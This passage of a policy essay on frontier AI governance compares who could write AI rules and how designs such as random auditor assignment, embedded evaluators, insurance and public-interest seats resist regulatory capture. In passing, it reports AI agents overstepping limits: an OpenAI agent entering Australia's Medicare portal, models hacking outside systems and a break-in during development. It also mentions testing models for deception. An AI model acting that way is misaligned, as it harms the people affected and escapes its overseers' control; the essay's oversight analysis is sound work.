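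A statute would help, however, only if it also limited those older powers. Otherwise, officials who disliked the result of the statutory process could still block a model by secret letter, and Congress would just have given them a second way to block models.

### Evidence that could settle the argument

The Pentagon dispute has already partly tested whether written rules restrain officials, because the supply chain laws had definitions and required procedures. The laws didn't stop Hegseth, which supports people who doubt that such rules work. But they gave Judge Lin a standard for judging his actions, and she ruled most of them unlawful. Her ruling came six months after he announced them, by which time a smaller company might have given in or gone bankrupt. Congress has also considered a narrower rule, in a defence spending bill that would have barred officials from using the label against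 an American company for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026).

Government records would help show why officials acted against Anthropic in June, especially Amazon's report, any technical review officials carried out before sending the letter, and their discussions about other developers. If officials tested the jailbreak on GPT-5.5, got the same result and still acted only against Anthropic, that would be strong evidence that they meant to punish the company. If they believed in good faith that Fable 5 was uniquely dangerous, the problem was more likely haste and poor procedure, which a statute could do more to fix.

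How the government treats other companies also helps show whether it is misusing its power. Anthropic wasn't the only developer it restricted, since it also delayed the wide release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 by 12 days. But that was a request made before a launch, while the order to Anthropic cut off customers who were already using its models. A fairer comparison would be between two models with similar test results, one from a company that supports the administration and one from a company that criticizes it. There are only a few frontier developers, so it may take years to collect enough such cases.

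If Congress passes a statute, the best evidence of whether it constrains officials will be how they act when a test result is politically inconvenient. Blocking a dangerous model made by an ally, or approving a safe one made by a critic, would suggest that it does. If officials favored companies for their politics even with published criteria and a right of appeal, opponents of the power would have a much better case for abolishing it.

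None of this evidence would reveal much about a government prepared to ignore the courts. Such a government could keep a licensing agency's forms and procedures while using it to decide who gets the strongest AI. The more important protection against that is for courts, legislators, rival agencies and the public to have access to comparable systems. The government's 30-day head start under Executive Order 14409 is probably harmless while each new model is only somewhat better than the last. It would be much more dangerous if AI systems improved so quickly that a month's lead was decisive.

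## Who could write the rules

People who argue about who should write AI rules usually have one author in mind, such as Congress, the companies or a panel of scientists. But writing a rule involves four tasks, and an author who is good at one may be bad at another:

1. setting the goal, which means deciding which harms matter and how much risk is acceptable;
2. setting the technical standard, which turns the goal into something people can test;
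3. judging compliance, which means deciding whether a particular company or model meets the standard;
4. changing the rule when the technology or the evidence changes.

For biological weapons, a legislature might set the goal that no released model should give a novice a real chance of making a pathogen. Scientists might turn that goal into a standard that untrained volunteers using the model must do no better at a set of laboratory tasks than volunteers using a search engine. An examiner would then judge whether a new model passes. The tasks might leak within a year, and someone would have to replace them.

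Whoever writes the rules needs to understand the technology and be independent of the companies the rules bind. They also need legitimacy, meaning that people accept their right to decide. They need to work quickly because models change within months, and they need broad reach because a rule doesn't affect companies outside its scope. No candidate has all of these qualities, but each task depends on some more than others. Setting a goal mostly requires legitimacy, while judging compliance mostly requires independence.

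### Companies

AI companies know more about their models than anyone else, and they often have draft rules ready before legislators do. Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal AI law in June 2026, the same week Sam Altman met congressional leaders.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on September 29, also began with a company. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced the idea to a conversation involving Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reported that he had sat next to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before. Zuckerberg circulated a draft, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, helped gather support. Huang and administration officials reportedly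 also helped shape the text.

The accord has fewer than 400 words, according to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026), and calls for four layers of control at companies. In October Trump set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and on December 3 the companies and the task force agreed on dates. The table lists the layers, as Mascellino describes them, with the dates from Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

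| Layer | What it does | Agreed date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal controls | Monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from getting into other systems in unintended ways | Timeline by December 31, 2026; minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027 |
| Internal team | Checks that the controls work and that the company fixes problems | December 31, 2026 |
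| External auditor | Assesses independently whether the controls work | Hired by December 31, 2026 |
| Board committee | Oversees the other layers and receives their reports | Aims to meet by January 31, 2027 |

The text reflects the companies' knowledge. Its controls cover models in training and models that hack outside systems. Both were part of what went wrong in 2026, and California's reporting rules mostly missed them. Drafting also took only about a week.

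But the companies kept almost every task for themselves. The accord sets no acceptable level of risk, and each company writes its own minimum standards. The companies must hire auditors a month before those standards are due, so an auditor could start work with nothing to check a company against. Stan points out that auditors also have no deadline for finishing. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so later changes are up to the companies too. Microsoft's and Amazon's leaders attended the White House lunch, but neither company signed.

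*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that companies had already taken or promised some of its steps. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) is more favourable to the White House's voluntary approach, describing it as in many ways a positive step, though one that leaves other questions unanswered.

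Weeks before the accord, Zuckerberg had reportedly told Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. If he drafted the accord to prevent a regulator the public needed, that would be corrosive capture. But Trump may not have needed persuading. On the day he signed the accord, he promised never to stifle AI. The accord also says that it may make sense to turn its steps into law later.

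Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release. Governments would build on the industry's standards and practices but keep authority over the requirements. That would use the companies' knowledge without letting them decide what is safe enough.

### When rivals agree on safety

Regular meetings between competitors carry a legal risk because American antitrust law bans agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement on how to test models for dangerous capabilities probably helps customers, but an agreement to delay new models gives them less to buy, as a cartel does.

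Good intentions aren't much of a defence. In the 1970s a society of American engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978, ruling that if the engineers thought competition was too dangerous in their trade, they had to persuade Congress rather than decide it for themselves.

Companies that work together on safety can also end up working together to avoid it. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of delaying pollution-control technology through an agreement to share it. The carmakers settled without admitting guilt.

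AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for an antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Some senators tried to add an exemption to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubts the sincerity of companies that want both safety regulation and an exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

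Rivals that would all gain from slowing down together could do so through a law or an agreement, so a sincere company might reasonably seek both a law and an exemption that permits an agreement. But a cartel would ask for the same exemption, so the request is weak evidence of a company's motives.

The companies may not need an antitrust exemption. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves them more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors about an exemption, and one of the positions it offered them was that none is needed because existing principles can already recognize genuine, narrowly tailored cooperation.

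For a slowdown, a statute would be safer than an exemption or reliance on existing law. Antitrust law lets rivals lobby together, and if Congress required a delay, companies would be obeying the law rather than making a deal with one another. Officials would also decide how long the delay lasted, which would remove the main opportunity for a cartel. Ferguson now heads an agency that could sue the companies over their meetings and is also a vice-chair of the task force that negotiates with them. That may reassure the companies, but they could quickly lose that reassurance if he changed his mind or was replaced.

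### Independent experts

The EU gave outsiders much of the work of drafting the voluntary code of practice that accompanies its AI Act. In 2024 the AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to chair the drafting groups. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Nearly 1,000 participants, including developers, academics, copyright holders and campaign groups, commented on three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. The Commission published the final code on July 10, 2025, about ten weeks after the legal deadline.

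The list of dangers changed along the way. The first draft named six types of systemic risk:

- cyberattacks;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of control;
- the use of models to automate AI research;
- persuasion and manipulation;
- large-scale discrimination.

By the third draft, developers had to assess only four risks in every case, and discrimination and automated AI research were no longer among them. Under the final code, developers still have to consider risks to fundamental rights, and to take account of a model's ability to automate AI research when they assess other risks.

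Experts are well placed to judge whether automated research is a danger in itself or a cause of other dangers, but knowing how models work doesn't settle whether mass discrimination belongs on the same list as a pandemic. The AI Act leaves that second question open, so the chairs had to set part of the goal as well as the standard.

Companies had better access to the chairs than most participants did. Developers attended dedicated workshops. In 2025, two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that everyone else had far fewer chances to be heard. The workshops had a practical purpose, since only developers could explain whether a test was feasible. But a campaign group could have sat in without making them less useful.

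The signatories the Commission listed in August 2025 included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it complies. This is a clear advantage over the White House accord, which has no law behind it and has no effect on companies that don't join.

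### State legislatures

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, had already dropped a plan for a new state office to oversee these models. Google, Meta and OpenAI still opposed the bill, as did several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 29. He wrote that the bill could give the public a false sense of security by focusing on the largest models, when smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous.

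Newsom then sought advice from a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment; and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. Their final report, in June 2025, favoured transparency, whistleblower protections, incident reporting and outside evaluation. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues trace SB 53's "trust but verify" approach to the report. The bill had mainly been about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster until Wiener rewrote it in July to follow the experts' advice. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

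SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, so it still concentrates on the largest models, which was the flaw Newsom gave as his reason for the veto. It differs from the vetoed bill in how much it demands of companies. The experts may have improved the bill, but they also gave the governor and the legislature a compromise that both could defend. On outside evaluation, the legislature passed a weaker law than the experts' advice supported.

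The experts weren't neutral, either. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047, and her start-up, World Labs, had money from Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that campaigned against the bill. Others have since moved on to organizations with a stake in the rules. The 2026 report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues on how to implement SB 53 lists the new employers of several contributors:

| Contributor | New employer | Its interest in SB 53 |
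| --- | --- | --- |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Anthropic | The law regulates it |
| Dean Ball | OpenAI | The law regulates it |
| Michael Chen | California Office of Emergency Services | Helps administer the law |
| Stephen Clare and Alasdair Phillips-Robins | Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy | Funds AI safety work |

These moves show that few people know enough to advise a legislature on frontier AI and that many employers want to hire them, though none of the moves proves bias. A state that waited for experts with no connections would probably get no advice. It can instead choose experts whose connections give them different interests, and have them disclose job offers as well as current jobs.

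### Congress and the states

California's elected legislators wrote SB 53, but Texans can't vote for them. Frontier developers sell the same models everywhere, so the strictest state can end up setting the rules for the whole country. That is a reasonable argument for a national law.

The argument becomes heated when a national law would override state laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use them. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The federal government would take over their standards on transparency, audits and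 whistleblowers, and state attorneys general could still enforce them.

The draft allowed penalties of up to $1 million a day, or about $30 million for a violation that lasted a month, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. Brad Carson, the president of ARI, still called preemption a "generational mistake", because it would turn the minimum set by today's state laws into a maximum.

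Recent history supports Carson. California and New York both dropped compulsory audits from their bills, and Illinois then enacted them. Under the draft, no state could have made such a correction for three years, which is several generations of models. Uniformity also has little benefit, because the state laws are nearly identical and only a few very rich companies have to follow their strictest parts. A federal minimum that lets states go further would therefore be the better choice for catastrophic risk, at least until Congress shows it can keep its own law up to date.

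Overriding state laws without a federal law to replace them would be much worse. The White House (2026) has proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws and create no new regulator. If it overrode the state laws on frontier AI, the United States would lose its only binding rules on catastrophic risk.

### A new federal agency

Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, want Congress to set up an expert agency. They borrow the idea of debt from programming, where shortcuts save time at first but make the code harder to change later. They argue that the government takes the same kind of shortcut when it stretches old laws to cover new technology, and they cite the June export order against Anthropic as one example.

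Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made a rival proposal for an industry body modelled on FINRA, which writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Altman, Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea. Ramzanali and Lenhart reply that FINRA gets its authority from enforcing laws passed by Congress and answering to a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. AI has no such laws or agency, so a copy of FINRA would lack that authority.

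The agency they propose would handle competition and data protection as well as safety testing and transparency. They have a point that the same companies cause problems in all of these areas, but the breadth is a drawback for catastrophic risk. Congress has tried and failed for decades to pass a general privacy law, and a safety law tied to one could be delayed just as long.

An agency can hire technical staff and study companies' confidential data, which a legislature can't easily do. But agencies can be slow. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the 16 federal rules it reviewed had taken about four years on average to write. If a rule on frontier AI models took that long, the models it described would be obsolete by the time it was finished. Congress could avoid some of the delay by writing the goal into the statute and letting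 the agency update tests and thresholds through a shorter procedure, with a right of appeal to the courts.

### Citizens' assemblies

In a citizens' assembly, ordinary people chosen by lot to resemble the population hear from experts and then make recommendations. Belgium held one on AI in early 2024, while it was chairing meetings of the EU's governments. Sixty residents met over three weekends. They were open to AI's benefits but wanted people to stay in control of it, and their report was one of many contributions to the EU's plans for the following years. The People's Panel on AI, a British group of 11 people, followed events around the 2023 AI safety summit and recommended a global body for governing AI, with citizens among its members.

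These results are too general to become law. Nobody asked either group how large a risk of catastrophe they would accept in return for faster medical research, which is the kind of question an assembly could usefully answer. Its members don't stand for re-election and own no shares in AI companies. They also hear both sides, unlike most people who answer a poll.

Ireland has shown that the method can work on a deeply divisive subject. In 2017, an assembly of 99 citizens recommended allowing abortion, which the constitution almost entirely banned. The assembly showed politicians that change was possible, and in a referendum the next year, 66% of voters decided to lift the ban.

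A citizens' assembly on AI would depend heavily on its organizers, who choose the question and the expert witnesses. If an AI company or a safety foundation paid for it, the other side would have good reason to distrust the result. Its members couldn't design a test for biological weapons in three weekends, and the assembly would disband before anyone had to judge compliance.

### International bodies

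Many of the people who may get hurt have no say in another country's national rules. Australians had no say in the American rules that applied to OpenAI when one of its agents got into their Medicare portal. A national rule also can't stop a developer abroad from rushing ahead with development.

Many proposals for an international regulator take the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as their model. The IAEA, founded in 1957, helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully and inspects them to make sure they aren't using it to build weapons. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sketches a version for AI. National governments would regulate their own developers, and an International AI Agency would check whether the governments were doing it properly. A separate agreement would let only countries that passed the check import the most advanced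 chips. That would give countries a reason to join, because nobody can train a frontier model without such chips.

Belfield thinks enforcement might be easier for AI than for nuclear technology. By his count, controlled nuclear goods each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, but many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies. Inspectors could also send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip busy with an undeclared training run would answer too late. If a company secretly used 1% of its chips and inspectors challenged 300 at random, they would have about a 95% chance of picking at least one of them.

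This works only in data centres that inspectors know about. The IAEA missed Iraq's secret weapons programme before the 1991 Gulf War largely because its inspectors visited the sites Iraq had declared. Belfield also assumes that dangerous models will keep needing enormous computing power, and says his proposals would be much less attractive if better algorithms changed that. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, are confident that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

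A bigger problem with the nuclear model is that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't oblige five countries with nuclear weapons, including the United States and China, to accept inspections. An AI agency that exempted the same countries would have no power over the two where most frontier developers are based.

Neither country seems ready to give that up. During President Xi Jinping's visit in September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. Trump made clear a few days later that he didn't want much more. "Because we're leading," he said, according to Rugaber and colleagues, "Why would I want to do anything?" The channel could still matter. The United States and the Soviet Union opened their hotline in 1963, nine years before they first agreed to limit their nuclear arms.

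### Which author suits which task

The strengths and weaknesses of these authors suggest a division of labour.

| Task | Best author | Who should contribute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Setting the goal | National legislatures, with states free to go further | Citizens' assemblies |
| Setting the technical standard | Independent experts, with a public agency making the final decision | Companies, which know what is feasible |
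| Judging compliance | A public agency with its own access to models | Outside testers, and one day an international inspectorate |
| Changing the rule | The agency for tests and thresholds, the legislature for the goal | Anyone with evidence that the rule has failed |

The table doesn't list companies as the best author for any task, but they contribute to the one where their knowledge is hardest to replace. Their agreements are also useful until a legislature acts, because the alternative is often no rule at all. Under this arrangement, no single author controls the whole rule, which makes capture harder. It also slows the response to an emergency, so a legislature would have to decide in advance who can act alone and for how long.

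The hardest part is keeping the goal separate from the standard. The chairs of the EU code changed the goal when they changed a list of risks, and an agency does the same whenever it picks a passing score. A simple check is whether people who accepted the same facts would still disagree, which would suggest that their dispute is about the goal.

Suppose everyone accepts that a rule would delay a medical treatment by a year, causing 10,000 deaths, and would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills 10 million people by 0.1 percentage points. Lowering that chance saves 10,000 lives on average, the same number lost to the delay. Some people would choose the rule because a catastrophe could do lasting damage to society beyond the deaths. Others would reject it because the deaths from the delay are certain. More research on AI can't settle this disagreement, and an expert's answer has no more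 authority than a voter's.

Evidence can settle only part of many disputes over who should write AI rules. Experiments can help show whether an auditor is competent to detect a deceptive model, but whether Texans should live under California's rules is mostly a question about federalism. In deciding whether to trust companies or governments, people can look at how often each has abused its power, but those who agree on that record may still disagree about which abuse they would rather risk.

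## Designs meant to resist capture

People who judge whether a company has met the rules need to be independent, but most people able to do this work get their income, information or next job from AI companies. Reformers have proposed several ways to weaken those ties, each of which makes some kinds of capture harder but leaves others possible.

### Private regulators under public licence

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes giving private firms much of the work of regulating AI. The government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses several private regulators, and each AI company has to hire one. That regulator writes and enforces the technical requirements. To keep its licence, it must show that its approach achieves the government's outcomes. The main attraction in an earlier version of the proposal, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), is that a market would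 draw money and talent into inventing better ways to regulate.

This design makes it harder for companies to capture a regulator by knowing more than it does, because a private regulator can pay for experts that a government agency can't afford. It also leaves lobbyists less to influence in the legislature, since legislators no longer write the details. But companies choose their regulator and have an obvious reason to prefer a lenient one. Jack Clark is also a founder of Anthropic, which would be one of the companies choosing.

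Hadfield and Clark rely on the licence to prevent a race to the bottom. That should work in areas like road safety, where the government can count accidents and compare regulators every year. It works badly for catastrophes. If a lenient regulator allowed a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, it would still have about a 90% chance of going ten years without one, and the government couldn't tell it from a strict regulator.

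*Both eyes open* (2023) uses game theory to model how companies and private regulators would adapt to each other. In the model, paying regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour works badly, because companies adjust their conduct to how hard the regulators look, and the regulators then lose their reason to look harder. It works better to pay regulators by default and withhold the money when the government finds that they missed something they should have caught. The government must be able to check the regulators' work, so a regulatory market still needs public experts.

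Independent verification organizations usually only test or audit developers against a standard. In 2025 Dean Ball proposed a voluntary version in which certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of models. This protection gives companies a reason to join without a legal requirement. It also makes the certificate more valuable, so a company would pay more to an organization that grants it easily. If an organization wrongly certified a developer, victims of that misuse would be unable to sue the developer over it.

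### Why auditors compete to be lenient

Credit rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis. Until about 1970, investors paid the agencies to judge how likely a borrower was to default. Then the agencies began charging the borrowers instead. A bank selling a package of mortgages could approach several agencies and hire the one that offered the best rating. Many buyers also welcomed generous ratings, because regulations let them hold less capital against highly rated securities. The commission that investigated the crisis for Congress found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's had given its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

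Some of this was honest error about house prices, but evidence suggests money also affected the ratings. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies of the agencies. In one, an agency's internal surveillance team judged complex securities more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side, and the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. The other study compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake.

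It's hard to keep auditors honest with penalties alone. Suppose a client is worth $5 million in future profit to an auditor, and an honest but unfavorable report has a 50% chance of driving the client away. Honesty then costs the auditor $2.5 million on average. If the government has a 5% chance of catching a false report, the penalty has to exceed $50 million to make honesty more profitable than lying. Raising the chance to 20% cuts that to $12.5 million. If the client can't choose its auditor, the auditor loses nothing by being honest, so even a small penalty is enough.

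Auditors' dependence on their clients is a particular problem in frontier AI because there are so few clients. An auditor that offends one of six developers could lose a sixth of its possible business, or more if the others hear that it is strict. The White House accord of September 2026 lets each company hire its own auditor anyway.

### Gujarat's pollution auditors

The best evidence that a different arrangement works comes from a randomized trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required its dirtier factories to hire a private auditor that visited three times a year and reported to the pollution board. The board recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed false reports could lose its certificate. But plants still chose and paid their auditors. They paid about 24,000 rupees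 (then about $500) on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. So some auditors probably weren't taking the measurements.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the board to test a new system at 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random half kept the old system. The other half got a package of four changes for 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
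- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant meeting the pollution limit, often by a suspiciously small margin. The new system cut false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully at the plants with the new one, which suggests the incentives made the difference, not the kind of auditor the system attracted. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that plants responded by cutting pollution by 28%, with most of the reduction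 at the dirtiest plants. Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015, using software so that officials couldn't choose the auditor either.

The trial tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much random assignment or central payment achieved alone. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depended on each other. Without repeat readings, a plant could bribe whichever auditor it was assigned. If plants chose their auditors, auditors would still want a reputation for leniency. And auditors would skip the work if the fee didn't cover its cost.

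AI regulators could copy most of this. New York already charges large developers for the office that oversees them, so a levy could pay auditors too. The regulator would have to set the levy itself, rather than negotiate the terms with the companies as the FDA does with drug fees. A second team could rerun a random sample of the tests. An auditor's opinion that a company's monitoring is adequate would be harder to check, because adequacy can't be measured the way pollution can. There are also far fewer auditors to draw from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the trial's first year, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI have both turned to the same small nonprofit, METR.

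The plants cut their pollution because the board punished serious violations. An accurate audit of an AI company would achieve much less if the worst consequence were a $1 million fine.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Auditors who see only a finished model miss what happened while the company was building it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of final versions couldn't have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for signs that they deceive their developers, wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees.

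Anthropic and OpenAI both started embedding outside evaluators in autumn 2026, on different terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced its arrangement with METR. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it can require redactions. The details for OpenAI come from the company, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

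| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluators | Six people from METR | Teams from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Limited to an agreed scope |
| Length | Ongoing | Four months for Apollo Research, six weeks for Transluce |
| What the company can do to a report | Require narrow redactions | Redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
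| What evaluators can say about the limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether the findings depended on it | The conditions and limits of the work, in Apollo Research's case |

Redactions have already affected one assessment. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the main finding: on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

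A committee of the British House of Commons then asked Anthropic about the redactions. Pip White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused to provide the missing material and wrote, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work." Anthropic may have a good reason to keep the evidence from competitors, since publishing methods for faster AI research could make the race worse, but that reason doesn't justify withholding it from a regulator that can protect secrets. A law could let companies redact the public report but require them to send the full version to the government.

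OpenAI's programme drew more criticism. Sam Altman had promised in September to give outside evaluators employee-level access, and researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of this (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, but praises the choice of assessors and notes that nobody was forcing OpenAI to hire them.

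The company's control over access is a bigger weakness than the redactions, because an evaluator that wants to come back has a reason to be polite, even if it refuses payment. Personal ties can influence evaluators too. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. Anthropic says that its evaluators shouldn't own its shares or depend on it financially, but one evaluator, Accenture, is a consulting firm that also helps clients adopt Claude. A conflict can also come from ties to a competitor. Goodfire, which now assesses OpenAI, has taken investment from Anthropic.

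Dario Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government examiners who work inside large banks. Those examiners have legal authority, which METR doesn't, and even they can become too friendly with their hosts. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. He found them too deferential to the banks, and one employee told him that within three weeks on the job, they had seen capture set in. Rotating evaluators regularly would help, as would letting a public body choose them and guarantee their access by law.

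### Insurers

An insurer that has to pay for a disaster has a reason to prevent one. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, examines when this is enough to make an industry safer. Trout works for an AI insurance company, so he has an interest in the answer, but he takes seriously the main objection, which is that insurance makes the insured company less careful because somebody else will pay. Insurance makes the public safer only if the insurer's inspections and conditions outweigh that effect.

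Some insurers help reduce the risks they cover. American Nuclear Insurers, for example, employs nuclear engineers to inspect power plants and bases its premiums partly on what they find. But an insurer pays for its client's legal liability, which isn't the same as the harm the client causes, and some cyber insurers have made things worse by hiring lawyers who helped clients bury damaging information.

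Trout thinks insurance could help most with rare, very large accidents that hurt people other than the customer. Companies are least careful about these because they couldn't pay for all the damage and their founders tend to be overconfident. But he doesn't expect useful coverage to appear unless the law requires it, and he thinks the design of that requirement matters a lot.

| | Requirement Trout expects to do little | Requirement Trout recommends |
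| --- | --- | --- |
| Who must buy insurance | Many AI developers and businesses that use AI | A few developers at the frontier |
| What it covers | Many kinds of harm, with catastrophes easy to exclude | Named catastrophic risks, with no exclusions for them |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Who may provide it | Almost any insurer, including the developer's own subsidiary | Only insurers with strong credit ratings, and no such subsidiaries |

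Ordinary insurers would probably refuse to sell more than about $500 million of cover. Trout would therefore encourage developers to set up a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and threaten to make the insurance industry form a pool if the developers didn't. He also favours strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it wasn't careless. Without strict liability, an insurer with no competitors might prefer low safety standards, because courts often judge carelessness by what the rest of the industry does.

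The main problem is that the insurer's losses have a limit too. In the earlier example, a model had a 0.1% chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. An insurer with $2 billion at stake would expect to lose $2 million from that risk, so it would not demand a safeguard costing $3 billion. Trout argues that beyond a certain size, larger damages probably wouldn't make companies or insurers much more careful. Even if he is right, their care would reflect the insurer's potential losses, which are far smaller than the public's.

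Insurance works much better for a cyberattack that costs a few billion dollars than for larger disasters, where it can only supplement a regulator. Insurers covered about $3 billion of the damage from the 2017 NotPetya attack, and cyber insurance remained profitable that year. A mutual insurer would also have a conflict of interest, because it would belong to the companies it inspects. INPO, the nuclear industry's inspection body, had the same conflict and needed a regulator that could close plants.

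### A seat for the public

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholars Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed "tripartism," which would bring a public-interest group into the dealings between a regulator and a company. The group would get all the information the regulator has, take part in negotiations between the two, and have the same right as the regulator to take the company to court.

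Tripartism works against the kind of capture that Laffont and Tirole described, in which a company rewards an agency for keeping quiet. If another group has the same information and can speak up, the agency's silence alone is worth nothing to the company, which would have to win over that group too.

The closest thing to a test comes from workplace safety, where many countries let unions appoint safety representatives with rights to information and inspection. A 1995 study of British workplaces by Barry Reilly, Pierella Paci and Peter Holl found fewer injuries where unions appointed the workers' members of safety committees than where managers decided alone. The study wasn't an experiment, so those workplaces may have differed in other ways. Workers see the hazards every day, but a campaign group would see little inside an AI company without a legal right to inspect it.

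Almost nobody in AI policy has such a right. Developers had their own workshops on the EU's code of practice, and the American framework for reviewing frontier models is secret. A group with a formal seat would at least know whether the government was applying the same standard to every company.

A company, or a donor with strong views about AI, could try to capture the group too, most easily by funding it. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed letting rival groups compete for the seat, so that a group that became too friendly with industry could lose it. For AI, two seats might be better, one for a safety or consumer group and one for an association of small or open-weight developers, whose members would notice if a rule was mainly keeping them out. Public funding would make both groups less dependent on donors.

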